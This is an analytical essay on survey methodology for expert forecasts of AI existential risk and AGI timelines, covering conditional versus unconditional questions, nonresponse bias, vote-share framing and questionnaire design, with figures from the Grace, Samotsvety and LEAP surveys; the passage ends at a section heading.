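*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the term "AGI" because they thought it would associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied.

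In one question, respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Two people ticked "never" for the 10% level, seven (4%) for the 50% level and 28 for the 90% level. So about five in six thought HLMI would one day be at least 90% likely to exist.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly matters at the 50% level, where only seven people answered "never". At the 90% level 28 people did, so the median of 2075 covers only the 142 or so who named a year. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median for the whole panel becomes the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which must be 2075 or later.

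The 4% is a poor guide to how many AI experts doubted AGI. In the same poll, 18% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim" in a list of research approaches to HLMI, so at least 20 people gave that answer without ticking "never" at the 50% level. Müller and Bostrom also reprint results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 50 of 123 people answered "never" when asked how soon machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. That is a more demanding event than HLMI. The format also made "never" a more likely answer, because someone who gave the event a 30% chance had no way to say so and may have found "never" the closest option.

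The question about impact had no such box. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 18% is therefore conditional on HLMI existing, has no time limit, and includes answers from people who had just said that HLMI would never be likely.

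The abstract instead gives "about one in three", because it adds the 13% for "on balance bad". It also applies this figure to the development of superintelligence, but the question was about HLMI, which is a lower threshold.

The average depends heavily on who replied. The 72 of 170 respondents who had attended conferences on AGI gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 24%, while highly cited AI researchers gave it 8%. If the four groups had equal weight, the mean would be 14%. All these answers are more than thirteen years old, so they are weak evidence of current opinion.

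### One survey, four wordings

Katja Grace, of the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, has led a longer series of surveys, starting in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It also uses the term HLMI but sets a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom did. In this survey, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

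Respondents first had to assume that HLMI would exist, then divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, each respondent answered one of three further questions, assigned at random. One asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no condition and no deadline. The second added a limit of 100 years. The third asked about the same outcome but named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

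| Question | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9.0% | 2,704 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| The same outcome, from inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

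The 2016 survey included only the question that assumes HLMI, and the median answer was also 5%. Even the 2023 answers are more than three years old, so the table is better evidence of how wording affects answers than of what researchers think today.

### Why conditional and unconditional medians match

Experts who doubt that HLMI will be built should give a lower risk figure for the unconditional question than for the conditional one, unless they think weaker AI is about as dangerous. In 2023 the medians were the same, but the unconditional mean was nearly twice the conditional mean. There are several possible explanations for this.

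Perhaps few respondents doubted that HLMI would ever arrive, which could easily explain why the medians match. The "future AI advances" question has no deadline, so people who merely expect HLMI to take a long time have no reason to lower their answer. Only those who think it may never arrive do, and Müller and Bostrom found few of them. A respondent with a conditional risk of 5% who gives HLMI a 90% chance of ever arriving should answer 4.5%, but hardly anyone would give so precise an answer.

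The version with a 100-year limit is a partial test, because people who expect HLMI late should give a lower answer to it. Its mean was 1.8 percentage points lower than the mean for the version without a limit, which could be chance. The difference should have been much larger if respondents had been thinking of the full automation of labour, because respondents to the same survey gave full automation only a 50% chance by 2116. They may have pictured something nearer, such as HLMI, which the survey's respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047. They may also have paid little attention to the deadline.

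Rounding can also hide the difference between conditional and unconditional answers. People tend to answer with numbers like 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. If everyone picks the nearest of these, an answer of 5% covers everything from 3.5% to 7.5%. Someone with a conditional risk of 5% could then give HLMI as little as a 70% chance and still write 5% for both questions. Equal medians therefore can't rule out a fair amount of doubt about whether HLMI will arrive. Grace and colleagues compared respondents by whether they worked in industry or academia and by where they had studied, and the conditional median was 5% in every group. This also suggests that many people chose a convenient small number.

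Some critics make a stronger claim, that people who write 5% mean something tiny. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of very unlikely events. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that someone who believes 0.0001% but wants to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. She adds that if 5% were a confused way of writing a minuscule number, the many answers above 10% would be hard to explain. Her arguments are a reasonable defence of the median, but they don't show that respondents could tell 5% from 3%.

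The match is unlikely to come from different people answering the two questions, because nearly everyone answered the conditional question and the survey software randomly chose who got each unconditional one. The means, 9.0% and 16.2%, confirm that something else is responsible. The gap between them is far too big to be chance, since the standard error of the 16.2% figure, a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved it, is about 0.6 percentage points.

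Respondents may also have missed the difference between the two questions. The question about "future AI advances" came after one that told them to assume HLMI, and some were probably still assuming it. Others may have skimmed the instruction to assume HLMI and given their overall view both times. Either mistake would make the two answers similar but would not make the unconditional one higher.

The means are therefore the puzzle. If *p* is a person's probability of HLMI and *q* is their conditional risk, the part of their unconditional risk that comes from worlds with HLMI is *pq*, which can't be more than *q*. The mean of *q* was 9.0%, so at least 7.2 of the 16.2 percentage points would have to come from worlds without HLMI. If respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance on average, AI would have to cause a catastrophe in at least 72% of the worlds without it. Hardly anyone believes that AI would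 be so much more dangerous if it never became able to do every job.

More likely, the two questions measured different things. A respondent may expect capable machines to permanently disempower humanity but look after people quite well. She would count that scenario in the "future AI advances" question but might put it under "on balance bad" in the HLMI question. The format probably matters too. An unsure respondent may write 50% in a single blank, but if she has to divide 100% among five outcomes, a large number for one leaves less for the other four.

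The gap is indeed mostly among the high answers. Assuming HLMI, about one in ten respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. On the "future AI advances" question, at least a quarter answered 19% or more. But no one has directly tested either explanation.

Answers to the question about control fit even less well. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI can't be more probable than a catastrophe caused by AI in general, because the first is one kind of the second. Yet respondents gave it a higher median and mean probability in both years. The 2023 difference in means, 3.2 points, is about 2.7 standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. It may also have acted as a hidden condition, since "future advanced AI systems" suggests that such systems will exist.

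This weakens an argument in the AI Impacts FAQ. Grace reasons there that if some researchers put the chance of a catastrophe within 100 years, or of one from a specific cause, at 5% or more, the group must put the overall risk at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the overall risk should be at least the 10% given for loss of control, but the median answer from respondents asked for the overall risk was 5%. It is safer to conclude that the typical answer was around 5% to 10%, and that changes in wording can move it by a factor of two.

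If wording alone has that much effect, we can't infer from the matching medians how likely researchers thought HLMI was. Dividing one 5% by the other would wrongly suggest that they were certain it would arrive. Grace and colleagues published the anonymised answers, so an analyst could learn more by comparing each person's two answers and checking whether the gap was largest for those who expected HLMI latest.

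### The people who didn't answer

Only 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part in its 2023 survey. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to respond, and that sceptics gave up when they saw questions about extinction.

The AI Impacts FAQ answers the second suspicion well. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Random assignment left each of the three versions of the extinction question with far fewer answers than the survey had respondents, which led some readers to think that few people had answered them. Grace also works out a worst case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and so were another 5% who skipped the later question. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the observed answers, and the answer at both is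 still 5%.

High completion has a drawback for studying AGI doubters, however. Everyone who saw the question that assumes HLMI answered it, probably because the software wouldn't let them continue otherwise. A respondent who thought HLMI was impossible still had to enter five numbers that added up to 100%. They may have put everything on "neutral", and a reader couldn't tell from the published average whether a respondent had done that or had seriously imagined HLMI and expected it to change little.

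Whether AI safety enthusiasts were more likely to take part is harder to settle. Grace's team described the survey's subject as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and paid respondents $50. Only 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence in the FAQ is that those who had thought about these impacts only a little or very little also had a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced the headline figure on their own.

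The team also compared samples of people who did and didn't respond. People in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, women at 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. Most of these characteristics had little connection with views about HLMI. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

But a fairly small difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents could change the headline figure. On the question that assumes HLMI, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if that share were under 48.6% among the 85% who didn't respond, about nine percentage points lower. Demographic checks can't rule out a gap of that size, because they don't show what people of the same age, sex and employer believe. The median might then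 be 3% or 4%, which would still be a serious risk. So the survey is good evidence that worry was common among AI researchers in 2023, but weaker evidence for the exact figure.

### How 38% and 25% became "two-thirds"

Professional forecasters can also mix up the two kinds of figure. In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in online forecasting competitions, published its estimates of AI risk. Eleven members answered each question. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

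The group estimated a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if someone develops AGI by 2070. It also estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) takes over by 2100, without assuming that AGI arrives. A writer summarising these forecasts divided 25 by 38 and concluded that takeover accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total risk from AI.

Eli Lifland, the member who had collected the forecasts, read the summary and pointed out the mistake, and the writer accepted the correction. The 38% is conditional on AGI arriving, while the 25% also covers futures where it doesn't. The group had given transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, an 81% chance of arriving by 2100. If a takeover requires transformative AI, the conditional probability of takeover is 0.25/0.81, or 31%. Dividing that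 by 38% shows that takeover accounts for about 82% of the risk.

Even the corrected figure is rough, because it combines answers to different questions. The 38% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, and the 31% is conditional on transformative AI arriving by 2100. If earlier arrival is more dangerous, the level of risk differs between the two conditions. The group also gave AGI, under a separate definition, a 73% chance of arriving by 2100. Using 73% instead of 81% raises the share due to takeover from 82% to 90%. The 25% and 81% are also pooled figures, and their ratio needn't match what the members themselves would have said.

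The question behind the 25% excluded futures in which a catastrophe strikes before sufficiently capable AI exists, but the question behind the 38% did not. Readers can easily miss this condition because the word "barring" introduces it.

The result also depends on which members are included. Before joining, five of the eleven had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Their figures were 23% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070, 14% for takeover and 86% for transformative AI. For this group, the same calculation attributes 71% of the risk to takeover.

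One could instead try to convert the 38% into an unconditional figure, but that requires the group's probability of AGI by 2070, which it didn't publish. That probability should lie between the group's 32% for AGI within 20 years and its 73% for AGI by 2100, so the unconditional risk from AGI that arrives by 2070 is somewhere between 12% and 28%. One more question, about takeover given AGI by 2070, would have made this guesswork unnecessary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that asked about some risks both with and without a condition.

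### Figures from 2026

In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question has a deadline but no condition. The published result doesn't name AI as the cause, so it is unclear whether respondents were meant to include nuclear war and pandemics. People work on AI safety partly because they worry about AI risk, so the 25% measures opinion within that field.

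The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security practitioners and published the full results in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). In the survey, 40% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people, so the median estimate must be below 5%.

The median respondent's best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032, so doubt about AGI doesn't explain that low figure. The definition of catastrophe may explain part of it. A third of the respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. That would arguably count as disempowerment under Grace's wording, but under IST's definition it is a catastrophe only if 10 million people die.

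Two other surveys reused Grace's questions with different people. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the "future AI advances" question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. The paper notes that the audience had chosen to attend, that respondents picked from bands, and that AI had advanced considerably between the two surveys. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. If respondents took that to mean that nobody slows AI down, they were answering a question with an added condition.

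Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasters who were roughly junior AI professionals. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In Grace's 2023 survey, 38% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Both questions assume that HLMI arrives, so doubt about its arrival shouldn't explain the difference. The forecasters who expected HLMI soon also thought it more dangerous, which is the positive covariance from the previous section.

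| Respondents | Condition | Outcome and time limit | Where doubt about AGI could show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: 170 experts, 2012–13 | HLMI exists | Existential catastrophe, no limit | "Never" box for HLMI dates, left out of averages | Mean 18% |
| Grace and colleagues: AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI exists | Extremely bad, e.g. extinction, no limit | Written "never" for HLMI dates, counted as 100 million years | Median 5%, mean 9% |
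| Grace and colleagues: random subset of the same people | None | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no limit | In the answer itself, and in the HLMI dates | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Samotsvety: 11 forecasters, 2022 | AGI by 2070 | Existential catastrophe from AI, no limit | Separate probabilities for AGI | 38%, trimmed geometric mean of odds |
| Samotsvety: the same group | No earlier catastrophe | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | In the answer itself, and in the 81% for transformative AI | 25%, trimmed geometric mean of odds |
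| AI safety leaders: 59 people, February 2026 | None | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | In the answer itself, and in the AGI dates | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| IST: national security practitioners, 2026 | None | At least 10 million deaths from AI by 2050 | In the answer itself, and in the AGI dates | 40% gave at least 5% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*: Harvard audience | "Unimpeded", in brackets | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | In the answer itself | Median in the 40–60% band, mean 50.5% |
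| Epoch AI: forecasters | HLMI | Extremely bad, e.g. extinction | HLMI dates | Three-quarters gave over 10% |

To turn an unconditional figure into a conditional one, a reader needs the same panel's probability of AGI by the same date and some idea of the risk without AGI. The conversion makes little difference for the safety leaders. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, so they probably considered AGI close to certain by 2100. If a respondent gives AGI a 95% chance by then and sees no risk without it, an unconditional risk of 25% becomes a conditional risk of 26%. IST's 40% can't be converted this way because it is a share of people rather than a probability.

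## Writing the questions: the condition, the date and the order

Readers have to guess at such conversions because most surveys omit some of the questions needed to calculate them. Economists have a similar problem. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that public debate often combines the question of how far AI will advance with the question of how those advances would affect growth and jobs. They asked survey respondents for the probability of each of three levels of AI progress by 2030, a forecast for each level, and an overall forecast.

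A survey about AI risk can do the same with five questions, in this order:

1. How likely is AGI by the end of 2100?
2. If AGI arrives by then, when will it arrive?
3. If AGI arrives by then, how likely is an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100?
4. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, how likely is an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100?
5. Assuming nothing, how likely is an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100?

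Suppose a respondent gives AGI a 60% chance, and puts the risk at 10% with AGI and 1% without it. Her overall risk should be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%, or 6.4%. If she answers 3% when the last question asks for her overall risk, her answers are inconsistent. Given her two conditional risks, 3% would be right only if she gave AGI about a 22% chance. She may still have been assuming one of the conditions, or she may not believe her own 60%. The analyst can ask her, as Karger and colleagues did when they sent incoherent answers back to their experts.

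### What a shorter questionnaire loses

Organisers will be tempted to cut some of the questions to save time and money. The survey by Karger and colleagues took eight hours on average to complete, and they paid economists and AI professionals $100 an hour.

If survey writers leave out the question about whether AGI will arrive, they can't tell people who doubt it will from people who expect it, or convert a conditional risk estimate into an unconditional one. The arrival dates also become misleading, because everyone who names a year seems to expect AGI.

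If a survey leaves out the question about timing, a 60% chance of AGI by 2100 could come from someone who expects it in 2035 or from someone who expects it in 2090. Readers couldn't work out that person's probability for 2040, or compare the answer with those from a survey that stopped at 2050. Asking for the three dates by which AGI is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have arrived is more useful than asking for a single year, which doesn't show how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual experts' uncertainty made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts.

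Unless a survey also asks about the risk if AGI arrives, experts may seem to agree while disagreeing about AGI itself. Karger and colleagues found a similar effect in forecasts of economic growth. They combined economists' forecasts of annual growth up to 2030 into one distribution, whose middle 80% ran from 0.7% to 4.6%. When the economists assumed rapid AI progress, it ran from 1.2% to 6.4%. The economists were less sure about growth in a world with very capable AI, but their overall forecasts partly hid this because most of them thought such a world unlikely.

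Leaving out the risk without AGI hardly changes the overall risk estimate of an expert who expects AGI, but it can remove most of the estimate of one who doubts it. For the researcher who gave AGI a 5% chance, nearly two thirds of the total risk came from worlds without AGI.

The other answers already imply a figure for overall risk, but asking for it directly lets the analyst check whether respondents understood the suppositions. If the survey has to be shortened, the direct question is the one to cut.

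Sometimes the conditional questions are redundant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of life satisfaction that were nearly the same whatever the speed of AI progress, mostly about 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040. If a pilot survey gives a similar result, one unconditional question is enough.

The question of whether AGI will arrive should come first, because people who have just imagined an AGI catastrophe will probably find AGI easier to believe in. When the question about overall risk comes last, some respondents will still be assuming whatever they were asked to assume in the previous question. That may have happened in Grace's surveys, where the unconditional question came after one that assumed HLMI. The question about overall risk should therefore include an instruction to drop any earlier assumption.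 Researchers running a large survey can also ask a random half of respondents to estimate the overall risk at the start, then compare the two halves to see how much the order matters.

### A condition that someone can judge

A condition needs a definition precise enough for people who disagree about AI to agree on whether it has come true. For example, LEAP's ninth survey, or wave, asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute could rule at once that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Nobody had to argue about what the question meant, though some forecasters may have felt that the event was close to what they had in mind.

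Conditions about AGI are harder to write. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports LEAP's eighth wave, defines AGI in two ways. The main text sets the threshold at the top tenth of professionals, with the cost limit already mentioned. In a footnote, AGI has to beat "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", with no limit on cost. AI could meet the first definition years before the second. A questionnaire should use one definition and repeat it next to every question that depends on it.

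LEAP's main definition suits questions about the economy, but parts of it would cause problems in a survey about risk. It covers only commercially available systems, so if a company lost control of an AGI it had kept for internal use, any resulting catastrophe would count as happening without AGI. This is plausible, since some LEAP forecasters mentioned that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. The cost limit has a similar effect, because a system that costs twenty times as much as a human expert could be too expensive for an accounting firm but still dangerous.

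LEAP also defined the event in its question as a vote in which more than half of its panellists agree that AGI exists. This makes it clear how to settle the question. It also means that someone who thinks "AGI" is meaningless, or that real AGI is impossible, can still estimate how likely other people are to say that it exists.

A panel's vote that AGI exists is a poor condition for a question about catastrophe. If AGI arrived suddenly and killed most people within weeks, the panel would never meet to vote, so the condition would be false in some of the scenarios the survey is meant to cover. It is better to ask about the risk if AGI exists, whatever a panel says, and to use the vote only in a separate question for scoring forecasters.

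The question also needs to define the catastrophe. LEAP's ninth wave asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and about catastrophes on that scale "directly caused by AI". Panellists' written explanations show that they disagreed about what AI could be blamed for. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. A rule would help, such as counting a catastrophe as caused by AI if it probably wouldn't have happened without AI. A pandemic from a virus that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help would then count, but one that spread naturally while hospitals were using AI would not.

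Finally, both questions need the same end date. If the probability of AGI covers the period up to 2100 and the risk question covers the twenty years after AGI arrives, the answers can't be combined to give the risk by 2100. A fixed end date keeps the arithmetic simple, but it leaves little time for a catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2095. An organiser who is more interested in how dangerous AGI would be than in the risk this century can add a question about the twenty years after it arrives.

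### Why the median date is 2057, not 2050

LEAP's eighth wave is a good model for asking about timing in two steps. Panellists first gave the probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then said when this would happen if it did. The experts' median probability was 80%. Their median forecasts for the timing, if it happens, were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

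In its headline, the Forecasting Research Institute shortened this to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". That is the median only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave a 20% chance that it wouldn't. To get the unconditional probability for any year, multiply the conditional probability by 0.8:

| By the end of | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional probability |
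|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | about 62.5% | about 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If F(t) is the conditional probability that AGI has arrived by year t, the unconditional median is the year in which 0.8 × F(t) = 0.5, or F(t) = 0.625. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the median at about 2057. The true median may be slightly earlier, because the experts' probabilities rise more slowly over time.

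The seven-year gap grows quickly as doubt about AGI increases. With the same conditional dates and a 67% chance of AGI, the unconditional median would be about 2065. Someone who gives AGI less than a 50% chance has no median date before 2100, although she still has to name one to answer the timing question.

The ninth wave's results are easy to misread in a similar way. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035. The unconditional chance of such an event by 2035 is 31%, so a headline saying that experts give even odds of a major AI disaster by then would be wrong.

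These calculations treat the median answers as if they belonged to one person. But medians of separate answers may not be consistent with each other, for dates as for risks, because the person in the middle on whether AGI will arrive may not be in the middle on when. The panel's true median date could therefore be some way from the 2057 that the published figures imply. An analyst with the individual answers can find the panel's median by working out each person's unconditional date, counting those without one as later than 2100, and taking the median.

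### Risk under slow and rapid progress

In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts to estimate risk in different scenarios instead of with and without AGI. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people.

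| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress by 2030 is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits the two later dates.

The 2% includes the risk from AGI that arrives after 2030, so it is not the risk without AGI. The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, but the risk estimate covers the years to 2100. AI could progress slowly until 2030 and still reach AGI in 2045, and judging by the eighth wave, experts put most of their probability on dates after 2030.

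Some doubters expect less progress than even the slow scenario describes. In the full description, which Karger and colleagues also used, slow progress includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. The scenarios still cover every possibility, because respondents only choose the one that fits best. But a respondent who expects AI to stall must either answer about a more advanced world than she expects or reinterpret "slow" to include her own view, and an analyst can't tell which she did.

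The institute's summary of LEAP's February 2026 wave gives no risk for the moderate scenario and no unconditional risk, but a reader can work out rough limits for it. The experts' median probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress were 23.7%, 50.2% and 20%. Medians don't have to add up to 100%, and these add up to 93.9%, so they need scaling up to about 25%, 53.5% and 21%. If the risk by 2100 in the moderate scenario is between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, moderate progress contributes between 1.1 and 5.3 percentage points to the unconditional risk. Slow progress contributes about 0.5 points and rapid progress about 2.1, so the total is roughly 4% to 8%.

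The scenario probabilities matter less than the missing figure. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14%, which would put the range at about 3% to 7%. Nearly all of the width comes from not knowing how dangerous experts think moderate progress would be, although they consider it the most likely scenario. Someone might consider moderate progress the most dangerous scenario if AI were good enough to help attackers but not defenders, and the total could then be above 8%.

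The range also has the usual problem with combining medians, and it mixes two survey waves with different respondents. Asking directly about overall risk would have given a better answer than this calculation.

### When the question is about a vote

LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The report on the first waves described this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of a world that most closely matched the rapid scenario.

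In late 2025, members of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the panellists hadn't given a probability of rapid progress. LEAP had asked them what share of the panel would choose "rapid", but reported the answers as if it had asked how likely rapid progress was. The blogger titotal, who credits another user, Yarrow Bouchard, with finding the mistake, distinguishes both questions from a third, which is how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than any other option.

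To show how far apart the answers can be, titotal imagines a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it wrongly if not. She should then give "rapid" a 36% chance of winning the vote:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

Her best forecast of the vote share depends on the scoring rule. If the organisers penalise the square of the error, as LEAP did, she should give the average of the shares she considers possible, which is about 35% in titotal's version of the example. If they penalise the size of the error, she should give the median, which is 20%. So one person with fixed beliefs could correctly answer 23%, 36%, 35% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring.

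Hardly anyone would do this in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were meant to estimate. At least one superforecaster said that he had misread it. Many others probably gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report may have been roughly right by accident, but nobody can tell from the answers how many did this.

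The researchers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. They also defended the design, arguing that a forecast of votes can be checked by counting them, while an opinion about whether progress was "rapid" can't be scored. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that even a panellist who would call any outcome rapid can usefully forecast what the others will say. He also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

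Being able to score the answers is a good reason to ask how a panel will vote, but not a reason to leave out the respondent's own probability of rapid progress. As titotal points out, someone who answers 50% to the question about the vote may think rapid progress has an even chance and trust the panel to recognise it, or may think the panel will vote at random whatever happens. Asking for both probabilities would distinguish these views and add only one line to the questionnaire.

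The correction removed only part of the confusion. Karger and colleagues asked how likely each scenario was to be the one a panel of experts chose most often, so the answers were at least probabilities. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that survey, says that economists gave a 47% probability that the moderate scenario "would most closely match the world in 2030" and a 14% probability that the rapid one would. That wording again presents a forecast of the panel's choice as a forecast of the world.

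The difference could be large for unlikely scenarios. If a forecaster thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress is rapid, an answer of 14% means she gives rapid progress itself only a 5% chance. The questionnaire also showed respondents the average answers from LEAP's first wave next to a question that asked for a probability. Those averages were shares of a vote, and some respondents may have used them as a starting point.

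The same caution applies to the 80% and the dates from LEAP's eighth wave, because they are forecasts of a majority's opinion. A panellist who expects her colleagues to recognise AGI late should give later dates than her own estimates, and one who expects them to declare it too early should give earlier dates. The February scenario probabilities came from a shortened version of the survey by Karger and colleagues, so they are probably forecasts of a vote too.

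### A difference between scenarios may not be an effect

The median expert in LEAP's ninth wave put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Readers may naturally infer that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths. The Forecasting Research Institute encourages something like this reading when it writes that the scenarios help to "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress".

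But a conditional probability describes what someone would believe on learning that the condition holds, which can differ from what would happen if someone made it hold. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that governments and AI companies will be careful and a 50% chance that they will be reckless. She puts the chance of rapid progress at 4% if they are careful and 36% if they are reckless. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if they are careful and 11% if they are reckless, however fast progress is.

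People are reckless in 90% of the futures with rapid progress, so her estimate of the risk given rapid progress is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1%, or 10%. People are reckless in only 40% of the other futures, so her estimate without rapid progress is 5%. She would correctly report that the risk is twice as high if progress is rapid, even though she thinks slowing progress would not reduce it.

LEAP's panellists also seem to have treated the scenarios as evidence about the world. They expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid by 2030. AI's abilities in 2030 can't affect how much criminals steal in 2026. Faster progress between the survey's close and the end of 2026 may explain some of the difference. The rest would have to come from panellists treating rapid progress by 2030 as evidence about the present,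 for example that current AI is more capable than it seems.

Other evidence favours the causal reading. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, which is a causal claim. The risks from causes other than AI also look similar in the two scenarios. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, so if AI's risk is 2%, the risk from other causes is also about 5%. This rough calculation with medians doesn't suggest that experts pictured the rapid world as more dangerous in every way. Greater recklessness about AI in that world could still account for part of the gap.

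Karger and colleagues face a similar problem with jobs. In the rapid scenario, experts expect the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the paper attributes about half of that fall to AI. Comparing scenarios is a reasonable way to remove the effect of an ageing population, since people age at the same rate in all of them, but it leaves in the effects of anything else that tends to come with rapid AI progress, such as looser regulation.

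A catastrophe counted in the risk without AGI could itself be the reason AGI didn't arrive by 2100, because it stopped the research. For example, if terrorists used a weaker AI to start a pandemic that killed a third of humanity in 2040, people might never build AGI afterwards. The risk without AGI has to include that pandemic for the conditional estimates to combine into the correct overall risk, even though the absence of AGI didn't cause it.

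The conditional risk is the right figure for someone who wants to know how worried to be if AGI turns out to be close. But deciding whether to delay AGI requires an estimate of the delay's effect, which the survey has to ask for separately. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how much each of six economic policies would change growth and the size of the workforce. A survey on risk could similarly describe a specific delay, including who would bring it about, and ask how much it would change the risk.

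### A sample questionnaire

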